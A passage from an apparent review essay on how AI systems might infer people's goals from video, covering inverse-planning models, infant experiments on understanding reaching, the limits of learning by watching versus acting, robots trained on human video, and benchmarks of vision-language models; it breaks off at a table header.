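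Suppose a man enters a kitchen and could equally well be heading for the fridge or the cupboard. The path he takes is the shortest way to the fridge, but it is 2 steps longer than the shortest way to the cupboard. If the likelihood of a path is proportional to exp(−waste), the fridge gets exp(0) = 1 and the cupboard gets exp(−2) ≈ 0.14. The probability that he wants the fridge is therefore

1 ÷ (1 + 0.14) ≈ 0.88

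Suppose a table now blocks the direct route to the cupboard, so that the path he took is the shortest way to both goals. The waste is zero for each, each gets a likelihood of 1, and the probability falls back to 0.5. His movements are exactly the same, but they no longer indicate which of the two he wants. A system that had learned only which movements usually go with which goals would miss this.

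The answer also depends on what the observer assumed beforehand. If the observer expects the man to go to the cupboard nine times out of ten, the same wasteful path raises the probability of the fridge to only about 0.45. The answer depends too on how reliably the man picks the most efficient action, which Baker and colleagues represent with a number, β. Multiplying the waste in the example by β, with both goals equally likely at the start, gives the fridge a probability of 0.73 when β is 0.5 and 0.98 when β is 2.

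Bayes' rule doesn't require the action to succeed, so the approach can in principle handle the woman who fails to get her can. Reaching up on tiptoe makes sense if she wanted the can and thought she could get it. The 2009 model was too simple for this, because its agents know everything about their surroundings and always move as they intend. It couldn't represent Ben's mistake about the anchovies either, though later versions add agents' beliefs to the model.

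### People and planners in a maze

Baker and colleagues tested the model with animations of a dot moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked places. They told participants that the dots were intelligent aliens that couldn't pass through walls. In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 of these animations, each paused partway, and rated how likely each goal was.

The most informative mazes tested the same inference as the kitchen example. They had a wall with a gap in it. Going around the wall was an efficient way to reach goal A, but a dot heading for goal B should have gone through the gap. When the dot had gone around and its latest moves fitted both goals equally well, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B. Without the gap, they rated the two goals about equally likely for most of the same journey.

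In the second experiment, people saw a longer path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, they saw up to four paths and predicted the route from a new starting place. The table shows the correlation between each model's answers and people's, where 1 is perfect.

| What the model assumes about the goal | Goal so far | Earlier goal, in hindsight | Route from a new start |
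|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Whatever the dot last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last row shows a rule of thumb that considers only the dot's most recent step. In the first experiment it did almost as well as the best planner, 0.96 against 0.97, and its worst errors came on the trials with a gap. So most of the time an observer can guess where someone is going from the direction they are facing. A video model could score very well on average by learning just that, and testers would need scenes designed to separate direction from purpose to detect it.

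The table also shows that no version of the planner fitted people's judgments best in every task. People seem to allow for changes of mind in some tasks and for intermediate goals in others, but the researchers had to try each version to find out which fitted. They also supplied the costs and the rules of movement. The high correlations show that people's judgments follow the logic of efficient action when the possibilities are few and clear, but not how an observer works out what the possibilities are.

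### How much someone wants something

Knowing that the woman wants the can is different from knowing how much she wants it. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that from early childhood people assume others weigh rewards against costs:

utility of a plan = reward of the outcome − total cost of the actions

They assume that people choose a plan with probability proportional to exp(utility ÷ κ), where κ measures how noisy their choices are. For a single goal, every route earns the same reward and only the costs differ, so with κ = 1 the rule reduces to the formula in the kitchen example. An observer can now infer the rewards and costs themselves.

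How much a choice reveals about what someone wants depends on the effort involved. If the woman fetches a stool and climbs it, she must want the can enough to justify the effort. If she picks up a can that is already in front of her, she may want it a lot or hardly at all. Refusals work the other way around. Leaving the can in front of her suggests she doesn't want it, while declining to climb for it reveals little. Liu, Ullman and colleagues found signs of this inference in ten-month-olds.

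Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe several of their own experiments with older children. In one, five-year-olds saw a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, then cookies over crackers when the cookies were closer. The puppet chose each snack once, but the children recognised that it preferred crackers. In another, two puppets took cookies from a low box and left crackers on a high one. One puppet was known to prefer crackers, and the other liked both equally. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, the children picked the one that preferred crackers, though neither had tried to climb.

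Even two-year-olds seem to consider how much effort an action takes when they judge character. In one experiment, toddlers watched one puppet start a musical toy on the first attempt and another start it only after several. When both puppets then refused to help a parent with the toy, the toddlers judged the less competent one to be nicer, presumably because helping would have taken it more effort.

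This brings inverse planning closer to inferring preferences but also makes the problem more difficult. The same action is harder for some people than for others, so a man who won't climb the stool may have a bad knee rather than little interest in the can. People also do some things for their own sake, so someone reaching toward the shelf may only want to stretch a stiff shoulder. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that people assume by default that actions are burdensome and outcomes rewarding, and consider other explanations only when that assumption doesn't explain what they see.

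### Near-perfect scores on the infant benchmark

On BIB, networks trained on video had trouble connecting an agent with the object it kept choosing. HBToM, a model built on inverse planning, has almost no such trouble. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) reports that HBToM identified the more plausible video in 99.7% of pairs on the Goal-Directed task, 99.2% on the Multi-Agent task and 98.5% on the Instrumental-Action task.

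The model is "hierarchical" because it keeps track of lasting traits of each agent as well as its goal in each video. One trait is which object the agent tends to prefer. With two objects, the model starts at even odds and treats each choice it sees as one more vote. After an agent has chosen the same object eight times, the probability that it will do so again is

(8 + 1) ÷ (8 + 2) = 0.9

If the agent then goes to the other object, the model has to sharply revise its estimate of the agent's goal, and the size of that revision counts as surprise. For a new agent, the model starts again at even odds, so the same choice is less surprising. The networks in the earlier comparison all performed near chance on this contrast.

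The other trait is efficiency. The model starts with a weak assumption that agents are efficient and updates it based on their behavior. This offers a compromise between the view that infants expect efficiency from every agent and the view that they expect it only from agents that have shown it. An observer could begin with the expectation and drop it after seeing an agent act inefficiently. HBToM scored 96.6% on the Inefficient-Agent task.

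Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave HBToM a great deal that a video learner has to work out for itself. HBToM read the identity and position of every object from data files instead of recognising them in the frames. The researchers wrote the rules of its world by hand, including what a key does, and programmed it to ignore objects an agent couldn't reach. They converted the continuous animation into moves on a grid and smoothed zigzags into diagonals. They also tuned its plausibility judgments on 220 artificial episodes that included implausible behaviour, whereas BIB's training videos show only expected behaviour.

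Much of the gap probably comes from HBToM's built-in assumption that an agent has preferences and plans around obstacles, since better information doesn't explain all of it. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, four of the six models used some data about the scene besides the pixels. Two of those four were networks trained to predict the agent's next position, and they did no better than chance on the Goal-Directed task. Recognising objects may not be the main obstacle either, at least in clean animations, because a variant of HBToM that first converted 3D scenes into symbols reportedly did about as well as the original.

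But BIB is a favourable test for a model like this, because BIB's designers decided which ending was plausible using much the same principles that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built into HBToM. Li and colleagues warn that such models may do poorly in real situations that their makers' assumptions don't cover. HBToM's high scores don't make it resemble an infant either, since infants' results on BIB were much more mixed. And on one version of the Efficient-Agent task, HBToM scored 94.9%, slightly below the network that only predicted the next frame. The planner's advantage is in tasks that combine several facts about an agent, such as who it is, what it chose before and what is in its way.

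### New obstacles

A built-in planner should be most useful in situations unlike those a system has seen. *AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar et al., 2021) is a benchmark designed around such situations. Its 3D animations cover four ideas from infant research: agents prefer some objects to others, they move efficiently, an odd movement may reveal a hidden obstacle, and the effort an agent makes shows how much it wants something.

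The hidden-obstacle videos show an agent jump while a screen covers the middle of its path. The screen then falls to reveal either a wall, which explains the jump, or empty floor, which makes the jump unnecessary. A model might learn to treat any empty space as surprising, so in some videos the screen reveals a wall too low to need such a jump, or one with a doorway. A model might also take the opposite shortcut and expect every agent to go straight to its goal, so other videos show an agent passing through a solid wall.

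Shu and colleagues compared a neural network, ToMnet-G, with BIPaCK, which combines inverse planning with a physics simulator. The network did reasonably well when the training and test videos were similar, but struggled when the layout of obstacles or the kind of scene changed. BIPaCK handled both changes better, but like HBToM, it had the advantage of working from the 3D state of the scene.

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021) describes the differences between AGENT's training and test videos as relatively minor. If so, ToMnet-G's difficulties are more serious, because small changes were enough to cause them. But ToMnet-G is only one network from 2021, trained on artificial scenes. Shu and colleagues conclude only that a model must either learn how agents plan or have that knowledge built in.

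### Two agents and the physics between them

A person's goal often concerns someone else, such as holding a door for them or blocking it. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to agents whose reward can depend on whether another agent succeeds. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds physical forces, because whether someone is helping or hindering often depends on who is pushing what and how hard.

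Their test uses PHASE, the benchmark on which Garcia and Isik tried their retrained V-JEPA encoder. Each of its 500 short animations shows two agents, drawn as trapezoids, moving around a flat space with walls, four coloured landmarks and round objects that they can grab and drag. Each agent has a limited field of view and a certain strength, and may pursue any of 36 goals, such as taking the blue object to the red landmark or keeping it away from there. The agents may be friendly, neutral or hostile to each other. In one animation, an agent too large to get past a barrier waits while a smaller one brings the object around, and then they carry it together.

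Ying and colleagues' model, SIMPLE, begins by guessing both agents' goals, their strengths and their attitude to each other. It then simulates what would happen if the guess were right. A planner chooses each agent's movements, and a physics engine works out what happens when they push, pull or collide. The closer the simulated paths are to the real ones, the more probable the guess:

P(paths | guess) ∝ exp(−β × total distance between simulated and real paths)

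SIMPLE keeps 15 guesses and revises them over six rounds. Each round focuses on a stretch of the animation where the simulated and real paths differ most, since the guess is most likely to be wrong there.

Ying and colleagues asked 200 people to judge 100 of the animations. The average person identified an agent's goal 78% of the time and the agents' relationship 89% of the time. SIMPLE was the most accurate model. Its probabilities also correlated with the spread of people's answers, at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships. The correlations were below 0.6 for every other model, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a network called SocialGNN that was trained on PHASE, and a planner that represented which things were touching or close together but not the forces on them. When the two agents had unrelated goals, the planner without physics identified only 35% of the goals, so rational planning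 wasn't enough without information about what the agents could physically do.

SIMPLE was weakest when the agents competed for the same object. It identified 59% of goals in these scenes, compared with 76% for people, although there were too few such scenes to measure the gap precisely. It often misclassified a competitor as an agent that only wanted to stop the other. This is a serious error for a system meant to learn what people want, because a shopper who takes the last can usually wants the can, not to deprive someone else of it. Two agents tugging at one object move together, and SocialGNN often misclassified them as partners.

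SIMPLE had advantages that make its lead over its rivals somewhat less impressive. It received the exact positions of everything in the scene, while Gemini had to work from the video. Gemini's instructions listed all 36 goals and explained the walls and landmarks, but omitted that the agents could see only part of the space. SIMPLE's simulator also appears to be the one that generated the animations, so SIMPLE was searching for goals that would make its own planner reproduce its earlier behavior. To check that the animations were realistic, Ying and colleagues had three people steer the agents by hand, and viewers rated the results about as humanlike as the originals. The paper doesn't report how SIMPLE performs on these videos, which would show how well it handles agents that don't plan the way it does.

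The average person may also be too low a standard for judging models. In a related experiment on PHASE animations, the most popular answer among viewers was right for 97% of goals, so the animations evidently contain enough information for a model to do much better than a typical viewer.

Google has since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with much stronger models, but there appear to be no published PHASE results for any newer vision-language model. The encoder that Garcia and Isik retrained did well at judging relationships, but they didn't test it on goals, where there are 36 possible answers instead of three and planning seems to help most.

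Newer work suggests that inverse planning can also handle more complicated physical actions. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) compares a model called GenEA with people. In the experiment, people either saw an agent's first action and judged which of two final arrangements it wanted, or saw the final arrangement and judged how the agent had begun. GenEA's answers had a correlation of 0.88 with theirs, higher than the correlations for simple rules and for a standard method of planning a robot's tasks and movements.

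### Who writes down the possible goals

A real kitchen doesn't come with a list of 36 goals, so someone has to specify what people might want, what they can do and what each action leads to. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) describes this dependence on hand-written goals and rules as a common limitation of Bayesian approaches. This dependence can also lead them to assign a high probability to the wrong goal. If the man in the example was going to open a window beside the fridge, but nobody had listed the window, the formula would still give the fridge a probability of 0.88.

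Language models are an obvious source of the missing knowledge, and several recent systems combine one with a planner. In CLIPS, which *CEMIR vs. FISER* describes, the planner uses what a person has done, and the language model estimates how likely the person would be to give a particular instruction under each possible plan. If the woman says "Could you get that?" while reaching up, her words are ambiguous on their own, but her reach suggests she means the can. *Who Knows What* (2026) lists other combinations, including LIMP, which reasons in words about beliefs, goals and social interactions.

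*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) fixes the structure of the probability model in advance and uses a language model to fill in the details of each situation. With the same structure, the probability model can infer either what two people want or what their relationship is.

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) relies even more on the language model. In it, a robot and a person build something together, but the robot can't see the person's view of the target structure. For each structure the person might have in mind, the language model generates plausible next actions. The robot compares these with what the person does and updates the probability of each structure, without computing the best course of action for each goal.

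This makes inverse planning far more practical, but it also changes what the success of such systems would show. The knowledge of what a sensible person would do now comes largely from text. Engineers still build in the procedure of listing possible goals and comparing how well each explains the actions, but that is much less than a theory of rational action. The procedure may be valuable because it forces the system to consider alternatives, though the list can still leave out the right goal.

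These hybrids also leave the problem of perception mostly unsolved. Ying and colleagues point out that the hybrids generally describe actions in symbols, such as "picks up the can", and that it is unclear how well they would work with continuous movement. Applying them to video still requires a way to recognize that a particular movement is a reach.

### The cost of simulating everything

Simulating every possible explanation is slow. If SIMPLE reruns all 15 guesses in each of its six rounds, it simulates a clip 90 times. At every step of every simulation, the planner for each of the two agents tries 1,000 possible continuations. That makes

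15 × 6 × 2 × 1,000 = 180,000

continuations for each time step, just to interpret two trapezoids. HBToM avoids most of this work, but only because its world is a small grid where it can quickly find the shortest path.

People recognise a reach almost at once, so they probably don't do anything like this calculation most of the time. Ying and colleagues agree, and suggest that people use rough simulations or simple rules when these are good enough. The maze results fit that suggestion, since the direction of the last step was nearly always a good guide. A practical system could do the same and run the full calculation only when the quick answer is uncertain. Faster computers and better search would also help, so computing time is a weaker objection than the need to specify the goals.

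### People who don't plan well

A more basic objection is that people aren't very rational. They forget things, take the long way out of habit, and fail to notice the stool beside them. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues partially answer this by saying that they are describing how people think others act, not how people really act. Utility theory fails to predict many economic choices, but it may still be good enough for inferring which can someone wants.

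This works well as psychology, because a model of how observers judge others should make the mistakes that observers make. An AI meant to help someone, however, has to identify what that person wants even when most observers would get it wrong. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues give the example of someone who fails to help when helping would have been easy. Onlookers may conclude that this person doesn't care, when in fact they wanted to help but planned badly.

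Inverse planning can allow for mistakes by lowering β, which treats them as random noise. In the kitchen example, that weakened every conclusion. But many human mistakes are systematic. A woman who keeps looking for her keys in the drawer where she used to leave them is acting out of habit, and an observer who knew about the habit could still work out what she was looking for. Adding habits, false beliefs and limited foresight makes the model more accurate, but it also gives the model more ways to explain any action. Having more possible explanations is a much bigger problem when the aim is to infer values.

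Still, the objection doesn't clearly favour learning from video over planning. A network trained on millions of hours of footage could learn to predict many human habits and mistakes. To recognise a mistake as a mistake, though, it would need to separate what the person was trying to do from what they did, which requires some knowledge of what would have worked.

### Learning to do the same inference

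A system might also learn to reach the planner's conclusions without running a planner. Ying and colleagues hope to train a network to reproduce SIMPLE's answers directly from the network's observations. Researchers call this amortised inference, because the system does the slow calculations during training and can then answer quickly. If it worked, engineers would need a model of rational action to produce the training examples, but the finished system wouldn't have to simulate anyone's planning.

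Supporters of learning from video would drop the planner from training too. They have a good theoretical reason to, because a perfect predictor would make the same forecasts as a perfect inverse planner. The success of SIMPLE and HBToM therefore shows that inverse planning is useful, but can't show that engineers have to write it by hand.

Learned systems have also improved without a planner, as Li and colleagues' transformer did on the Goal-Directed task, though it remained far below HBToM.

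The example of the man in the kitchen suggests a better test than another average score. Researchers could show a video model the man taking the same path twice, once across an open floor and once with a table blocking the direct route to the cupboard, and then show him turning to the cupboard. The turn should be surprising when the floor is open and much less so when the table is in the way. Passing this test requires accounting for which routes are possible as well as what people want. The routes may be the harder part for V-JEPA, given the first version's trouble with solid objects.

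## The case that watching must be joined to acting

Children learn that tables block the way partly by bumping into them, whereas V-JEPA learns only from video. The prediction argument uses infants as evidence that watching can be enough, but infants also act. If they understand other people's reaches because they reach for things themselves, they tell us little about what a system could learn by watching alone.

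### Three accounts of how infants get started

Elizabeth Spelke thinks infants begin with a few abstract ideas about agents, which then guide what they learn. In the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines' *What do infants know about actions they cannot yet perform?*, she explains that infants know almost nothing about how to pick up a ball, but they already grasp that people cause their own actions, act efficiently and change things by acting.

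Renée Baillargeon credits infants with more than Spelke does, including an early understanding of what agents want and believe. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning* (Treger and Ullman, 2025) describes an experiment that she and Yuyan Luo ran with five-month-olds. Infants who had seen a box start moving by itself later expected it to keep going to the same object, as if the box preferred that object. They can hardly have learned this from their own experience of acting, because a box is so unlike them. However, they could form this expectation without understanding beliefs, and the failed replications of the false-belief studies weaken Baillargeon's account more than Spelke's.

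Amanda Woodward and Jessica Sommerville think infants build much of their understanding from their own actions. To reach for a ball, an infant has to represent the ball as the goal of the movement, and she can use the same representation when someone else reaches. In one of their studies, ten-month-olds who were better at pulling a cloth to get a toy were also better at recognising that someone else was pulling a cloth to get a toy. Critics ask how infants come to understand their own goals in the first place, if all they experience is light, sound and movement.

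If Spelke or Baillargeon is right, a machine wouldn't need a body, though it might need some built-in idea of an agent. But if Woodward and Sommerville are right, a machine that only watches lacks what infants mainly learn from, which is their own actions.

### Sticky mittens

The cloth-pulling result is inconclusive because infants who are ahead in one skill may be ahead in others. A better test is to give some infants practice at grasping before they could normally do it. Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005) did this in *Action experience alters 3-month-old infants' perception of others' actions* by putting mittens with Velcro palms on three-month-olds, who could then pick up a toy bear or ball by batting at it. Each infant had 200 seconds of practice.

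The infants also took Woodward's test with the swapped toys, and the actor wore a similar mitten. Of the 15 infants who had practised first, 11 looked longer when the actor took the other toy, compared with four of the 15 who practised afterwards. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

Infants who spent more time looking at a toy while touching it with the mittens showed a stronger effect (a correlation of 0.57). Time spent looking at the toys, with or without touching them, was more weakly correlated with the effect (0.18). That seems to favour acting over looking, but with at most 15 infants, the difference could easily be chance. A bigger problem is that the comparison group had no training before the test. Infants using the mittens also see toys stick to the mittens and move, and watching someone else do this might have worked just as well, as Sommerville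 and colleagues acknowledge.

Gerson and Woodward (2014), in *Learning from their own actions*, tested that possibility. Thirty infants used the mittens, and another 30 each watched an experimenter move the toys with a mitten for at least as long as a matched infant had. Using the mittens helped infants recognise the actor's goal more than watching did. Sommerville and other colleagues had found something similar in ten-month-olds, who understood someone pulling a toy closer with a cane if they had practised it themselves but not if they had only watched. The comparison isn't perfect, because infants' view of their own hands differs from their view of someone else's.

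The benefit was also narrow. It disappeared when the actor reached for different toys, which is odd if the infants had learned what reaching is for. In *First-person action experience reveals sensitivity to action efficiency in prereaching infants*, Skerry, Carey and Spelke (2013) gave infants the same kind of practice and then showed them someone reaching over a barrier. When the barrier was removed, the infants looked longer if the person still reached as though it were there. The practice had involved no barriers, so the infants probably had some sense of efficiency before it.

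*The sticky mittens paradigm* (van den Berg and Gredebäck, 2020), a review of 17 studies, concludes that training with the mittens reliably changes how infants perceive other people's actions. It counts six supporting studies, but the infants in one of them never wore mittens, which leaves five. It also finds only weak evidence that the mittens improve infants' own reaching. If the training barely improves reaching, the change in infants' understanding may not come from a new motor skill.

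### Infants who can't yet reach

*Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants* (Liu, Brooks and Spelke, 2019) tested whether 152 three-month-olds could recognise a needless detour without mittens or any other training. An actor first reached over a barrier for a ball. With the barrier gone, she reached either straight for the ball or along the same curved path as before.

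| What the infants saw | Looking at the detour | Looking at the direct reach |
|---|---|---|
| A gloved hand picks up the ball | 18.0 s | 16.8 s |
| A bare hand picks up the ball | 9.7 s | 8.0 s |
| A touch makes the ball light up | 15.4 s | 12.4 s |
| The same, but the barrier was never in the way | 8.8 s | 10.1 s |
| The ball lights up half a second later, without a touch | 15.3 s | 16.4 s |
| Replication with a touch | 12.2 s | 7.8 s |
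| Replication without a touch | 11.4 s | 12.9 s |

Infants reliably looked longer at the detour when a touch changed the ball. This effect disappeared when two centimetres and half a second separated the hand from the change. Liu and colleagues preregistered the replication, which makes the result more trustworthy than most in this field. The evidence that infants understood a bare hand picking up the ball was weaker (p = .043).

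It is less clear that the infants expected efficiency. Liu and colleagues note that the infants might have looked longer because the barrier had vanished from a path they knew. But that wouldn't explain why the touch mattered, unless infants follow a hand's path closely only when the hand makes something happen.

*Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, Liu and Spelke, 2023) offers an explanation for why untrained three-month-olds fail Woodward's test. If someone always reaches for the bear on the left, she may want the bear, or she may want whatever is on the left. Older infants assume that reaches are for objects, but three-month-olds may consider both possibilities, in which case neither test event should surprise them.

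So Woo and colleagues gave infants evidence of whether an actor's goal was an object or a place. In one experiment, he reached for the same object in two different places, and infants then looked longer when he reached for another object (13.2 seconds versus 9.5). In another, he reached to the same place for two different objects, and infants looked longer when he reached somewhere else (13.2 seconds versus 7.3). They needed at most 14 reaches to learn this. When the actor looked away and the back of his hand fell on the object, infants did not form this expectation. These infants couldn't reach for objects themselves, and had learned one person's goal just by watching.

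Woo and colleagues suggest that the mittens may work by showing infants that touching an object makes it move. If so, the experience matters because it teaches infants about a cause, which they could also learn by watching a clear enough demonstration.

Neither study shows where the underlying ideas come from. Liu and colleagues allow that infants might have them from birth or might learn them by observing people during their first three months. The second possibility would be encouraging for training models on video. But three-month-olds also have some experience of acting, since newborns stretch their arms towards things and fetuses move their hands. Van den Berg and Gredebäck describe a proposal that infants learn about efficient paths by noticing how their own arms stray from a straight line, perhaps starting in the womb. Infants don't need to be able to grasp things to understand reaches,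 but no experiment has tested an infant who has never moved.

Later in the first year, acting and watching both seem to help. According to *Infants infer and predict coherent event interactions*, infants are better at predicting where a hand is going when they can perform the action themselves, and also when they have often watched that kind of agent.

### Learning hands and gaze from video

Machines allow a cleaner test, because engineers can build a model that never acts. In *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) built a model that learned to find people's hands and follow their gaze from about 65 minutes of video, with neither hands nor gaze labelled.

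Hands are hard to discover this way because they are small, constantly change shape and don't stand out. When the researchers used three general methods for picking out interesting parts of a picture, fewer than 2% of the selected regions showed hands.

Their model instead starts with a bias towards "mover events", in which something moving reaches something still and makes it move or change. It divides each frame into small squares and flags any square that looks different after motion has entered, stayed briefly and left. About 65% of the flagged regions showed hands.

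A classifier trained on these regions was right 97% of the time when it identified a hand, but it found only 2% of hands, mostly ones gripping objects. The model then tracked those hands for up to two seconds to collect other hand shapes, and learned where hands usually are in relation to the face and arms. Learning new shapes helped it learn new body positions, which in turn helped it learn more shapes. After three rounds, it did almost as well as a system trained with human labels.

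The model also learned to estimate where people were looking from the same mover events. People usually look at an object as they take hold of it, so each event provided an image of a face and a good guess at where the person was looking. On new people, the model's estimates were nearly as accurate as those of human observers who saw the same cropped faces.

The model had some help, including a ready-made face detector, and locating a hand falls far short of knowing what its owner wants. But it shows that watching can teach a system a lot if it picks out the right events. The bias also resembles what Liu and colleagues found in infants, who reacted to the detour only when a touch changed the ball. It may appear very early in development, since *When shapes are more than shapes* reports that babies only a few days old prefer shapes that move as if alive.

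Ullman and colleagues also trained the model on pictures of an observer's own hands, and it learned less from these than from mover events. This counts against the idea that infants learn about hands mainly by looking at their own, but not against Woodward and Sommerville's account, because pictures leave out what it is like to control a hand.

The 2025 follow-up by Treger and Ullman studied goals instead of hands. They trained two networks to predict whether an icon would go left or right after two objects had swapped places. Animate icons, such as a girl, followed their object to its new place, while inanimate ones, such as a suitcase, went to the same place as before. One network received a label marking the icon as animate or inanimate, and the other had to infer this. With 320 training examples, the first reached 100% accuracy and the second about 80%. With four times as many examples,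 the second reached only 87%.

Treger and Ullman correctly conclude that early concepts make later learning easier, but here the label supplies the hardest part of the answer, because the correct rule depends entirely on it. In a more convincing experiment, the first network learned to distinguish the two kinds by whether they moved by themselves. It then did nearly perfectly on the prediction task, while a network trained on everything at once improved from about 60% to 85% as its training set grew. Even so, the researchers had chosen the useful concept in advance.

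Treger and Ullman also tested eight vision-language models on animations of the same kind. For animate figures, GPT-5.2 got 84% right and Qwen 3.5 Plus 85%, compared with 75% for human adults. They write that six of the eight models scored between 35% and 53%, but their table shows five. The two highest scores suggest that large models can pick up this distinction without special training, though they may have learned it from text.

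### What an actor can find out

The evidence so far suggests that watching can teach a good deal. The best argument for acting as well is that an actor can test causes by changing one thing and seeing what follows, while a passive observer sees only which actions go with which outcomes.

Suppose a model watches silent kitchen videos in which a woman sometimes raises her hand and a man sometimes comes to help. In half of the clips she calls out to him, but the model can't hear her. When she calls, she raises her hand 90% of the time and he comes 90% of the time. When she doesn't call, each happens 10% of the time. He responds only to the call and ignores her hand.

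In the clips where she raises her hand, she has called in 90% of them, so

P(he comes | hand raised) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

When her hand stays down, he comes only 18% of the time. Raising a hand looks like an excellent way to get help. But if someone made her raise it at random, whether or not she had called, then

P(he comes | do(hand raised)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

The result would be the same with her hand down. In notation associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, "do" means that someone sets the action from outside instead of just observing it. A million more silent clips would make the model's estimate of 0.82 more precise but no closer to 0.5. A robot in the same kitchen could raise its arm a few times and discover that nothing happens.

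A model can predict the next few seconds without this information, because 0.82 is the right forecast for what it will see. The mistake matters once a system acts on what it has learned. It also matters for understanding intentions, because calling an action a means to an end implies that the action helps bring about that end. If a cook always taps a jar before opening it, a viewer can't tell whether the tap loosens the lid or is only a habit, but someone with a jar can test this by trying to open it without tapping.

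### Interventions made by other people

Supporters of learning from video can reply that footage is full of interventions by the people in it. When a woman flicks a switch and a lamp comes on, the viewer sees the result of an experiment without having to do it. *Giving the Giggles* suggests that young children may learn about causes in much this way and base their early causal reasoning on their understanding of other people's goal-directed actions. Woo's three-month-olds also benefited from someone else's choices, because the actor's varied reaches separated the object from the place.

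This reply greatly weakens the claim that a system must act for itself. If some people tap the jar and others don't, for reasons unrelated to how tight the lid is, a viewer can compare them. The viewer can also make up for an unseen cause if other footage, such as kitchen videos with sound, reveals it.

People in videos act for reasons. They take an umbrella because it looks like rain, and they tap the jars that look tight. Their reasons are often connected with the outcome, and they are exactly what the viewer is trying to learn. People also rarely do things they expect to fail, so footage contains few of the most informative comparisons. The video generators in the Flip Test had this sort of trouble with boxes about to tip off tables. A model that can act can choose the experiment that would resolve its uncertainty, such as pushing the box a little further, while a model that only watches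 can learn from that experiment only if somebody filmed it.

Acting has limits too. A robot can test whether tapping loosens lids, but it can't make a person want beans instead of chickpeas to see how her reach changes. To learn her goals, it would do better to put both cans near her, or ask her.

### Robots that watch people

Robotics researchers have a practical reason to join watching and acting. Recording a robot while a person steers it is slow, while human video is plentiful. *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* (2026) cites two earlier projects in which people could record demonstrations about 4.6 and 10 times faster with their own hands than by steering a robot. But a video of a hand doesn't show which commands the robot should send to its motors.

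One solution is to learn from robots what movements mean and then apply this to people. *CLAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first builds a vocabulary of actions from recordings of robots, so that each entry corresponds to something a robot can do. It then matches changes in human video to these entries. *ACE-Ego-0* (2026) instead estimates people's hand movements in first-person video and converts them into robot format. Its training data combined 1,480 hours of such video with 4,530 hours from robots and simulations, and adding the human video consistently improved results.

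The clearest evidence that acting makes watching more useful comes from *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). It tested a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and an instruction and outputs robot movements, on four kinds of situation that appeared only in videos of people, not in its robot data. Adding these videos to the training nearly doubled the robot's performance, but only if the model had already trained on robot data covering enough different scenes, tasks and robot bodies.

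Video without a record of actions can help as well. In *Dual-Stream Diffusion for World-Model Augmented Vision-Language-Action Model* (2025), pretraining on such video raised average success on a set of simulated kitchen tasks from 50.1% to 58.5%. However, the footage showed robots, so the model didn't have to learn how a human hand's movements correspond to a gripper's. It still needed 100 demonstrations with recorded actions for each task.

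These results show that action data help robots use what they see, but not that a system must act to understand people. Most of the robot data come from demonstrations, many of them by people steering the machines, so the models, like video encoders, don't choose their own experiments. The tests also measure whether the robot completes a task someone has specified. A robot could learn to fetch cans from thousands of human videos and still not realise that the woman in the kitchen clip would like someone to fetch one.

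## How well current multimodal models infer intentions from video

Researchers can test whether a vision-language model understands intentions directly, by showing it a clip and asking why someone did something or what they will do next. A robot's success rate, by contrast, is weak evidence of whether it knows what a person wants. Published scores for vision-language models range from about half the human score to slightly above it. Much of that spread comes from differences between the tests.

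### What a sound test needs

A score of 60% means little without knowing how well people do on the same questions and how well guessing would do. Guessing averages 50% on true-or-false questions and 20% on questions with five options. Researchers also need to test models without the video, since leading models can answer many video questions from the wording alone.

The last requirement is matched clips, in which one change alters the intention. In one version of the kitchen clip, the woman might look at the can before she stretches, and in the other she might rub her shoulder. A model that answers "she wants the can" both times is relying only on what people near shelves usually want.

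*VIRA-Bench* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies most of these checks to clips of online tutoring. One question might be whether a student typed a word because the teacher had circled it. The researchers had two models try every question without the clip or the transcript, and dropped the 10.6% that both got right. Two models guessing independently among four options would both be right about 6% of the time, so few questions gave the answer away. The best of 11 models scored 61.3%, while experts scored 91.0% on a sample of 200 questions. In five models, removing the video lowered scores by 13 to 22 points on questions about visible events. Shuffling the video lowered scores by 12 to 19 points on questions about what led to what. The questions concern cause and effect in a lesson more than intentions, but few tests of intention have controls this good.

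Several benchmarks test models on intentions more directly. EscherVerse (Gu, Gong and colleagues, 2026, *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning*) is built from short online videos. EgoToM uses footage from wearable cameras, with questions about the wearer. *Video-Only ToM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares models on EgoToM without any added description of the video. *IntentVLM* (Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026) presents a model trained for IntentQA, a multiple-choice test about why people act as they do. CFG-Bench (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Description*) requires models to explain intentions in their own words. O-IN-Bench (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?*) tests models' replies to spoken requests in videos.

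| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Best model | Its score | People | Date of results |
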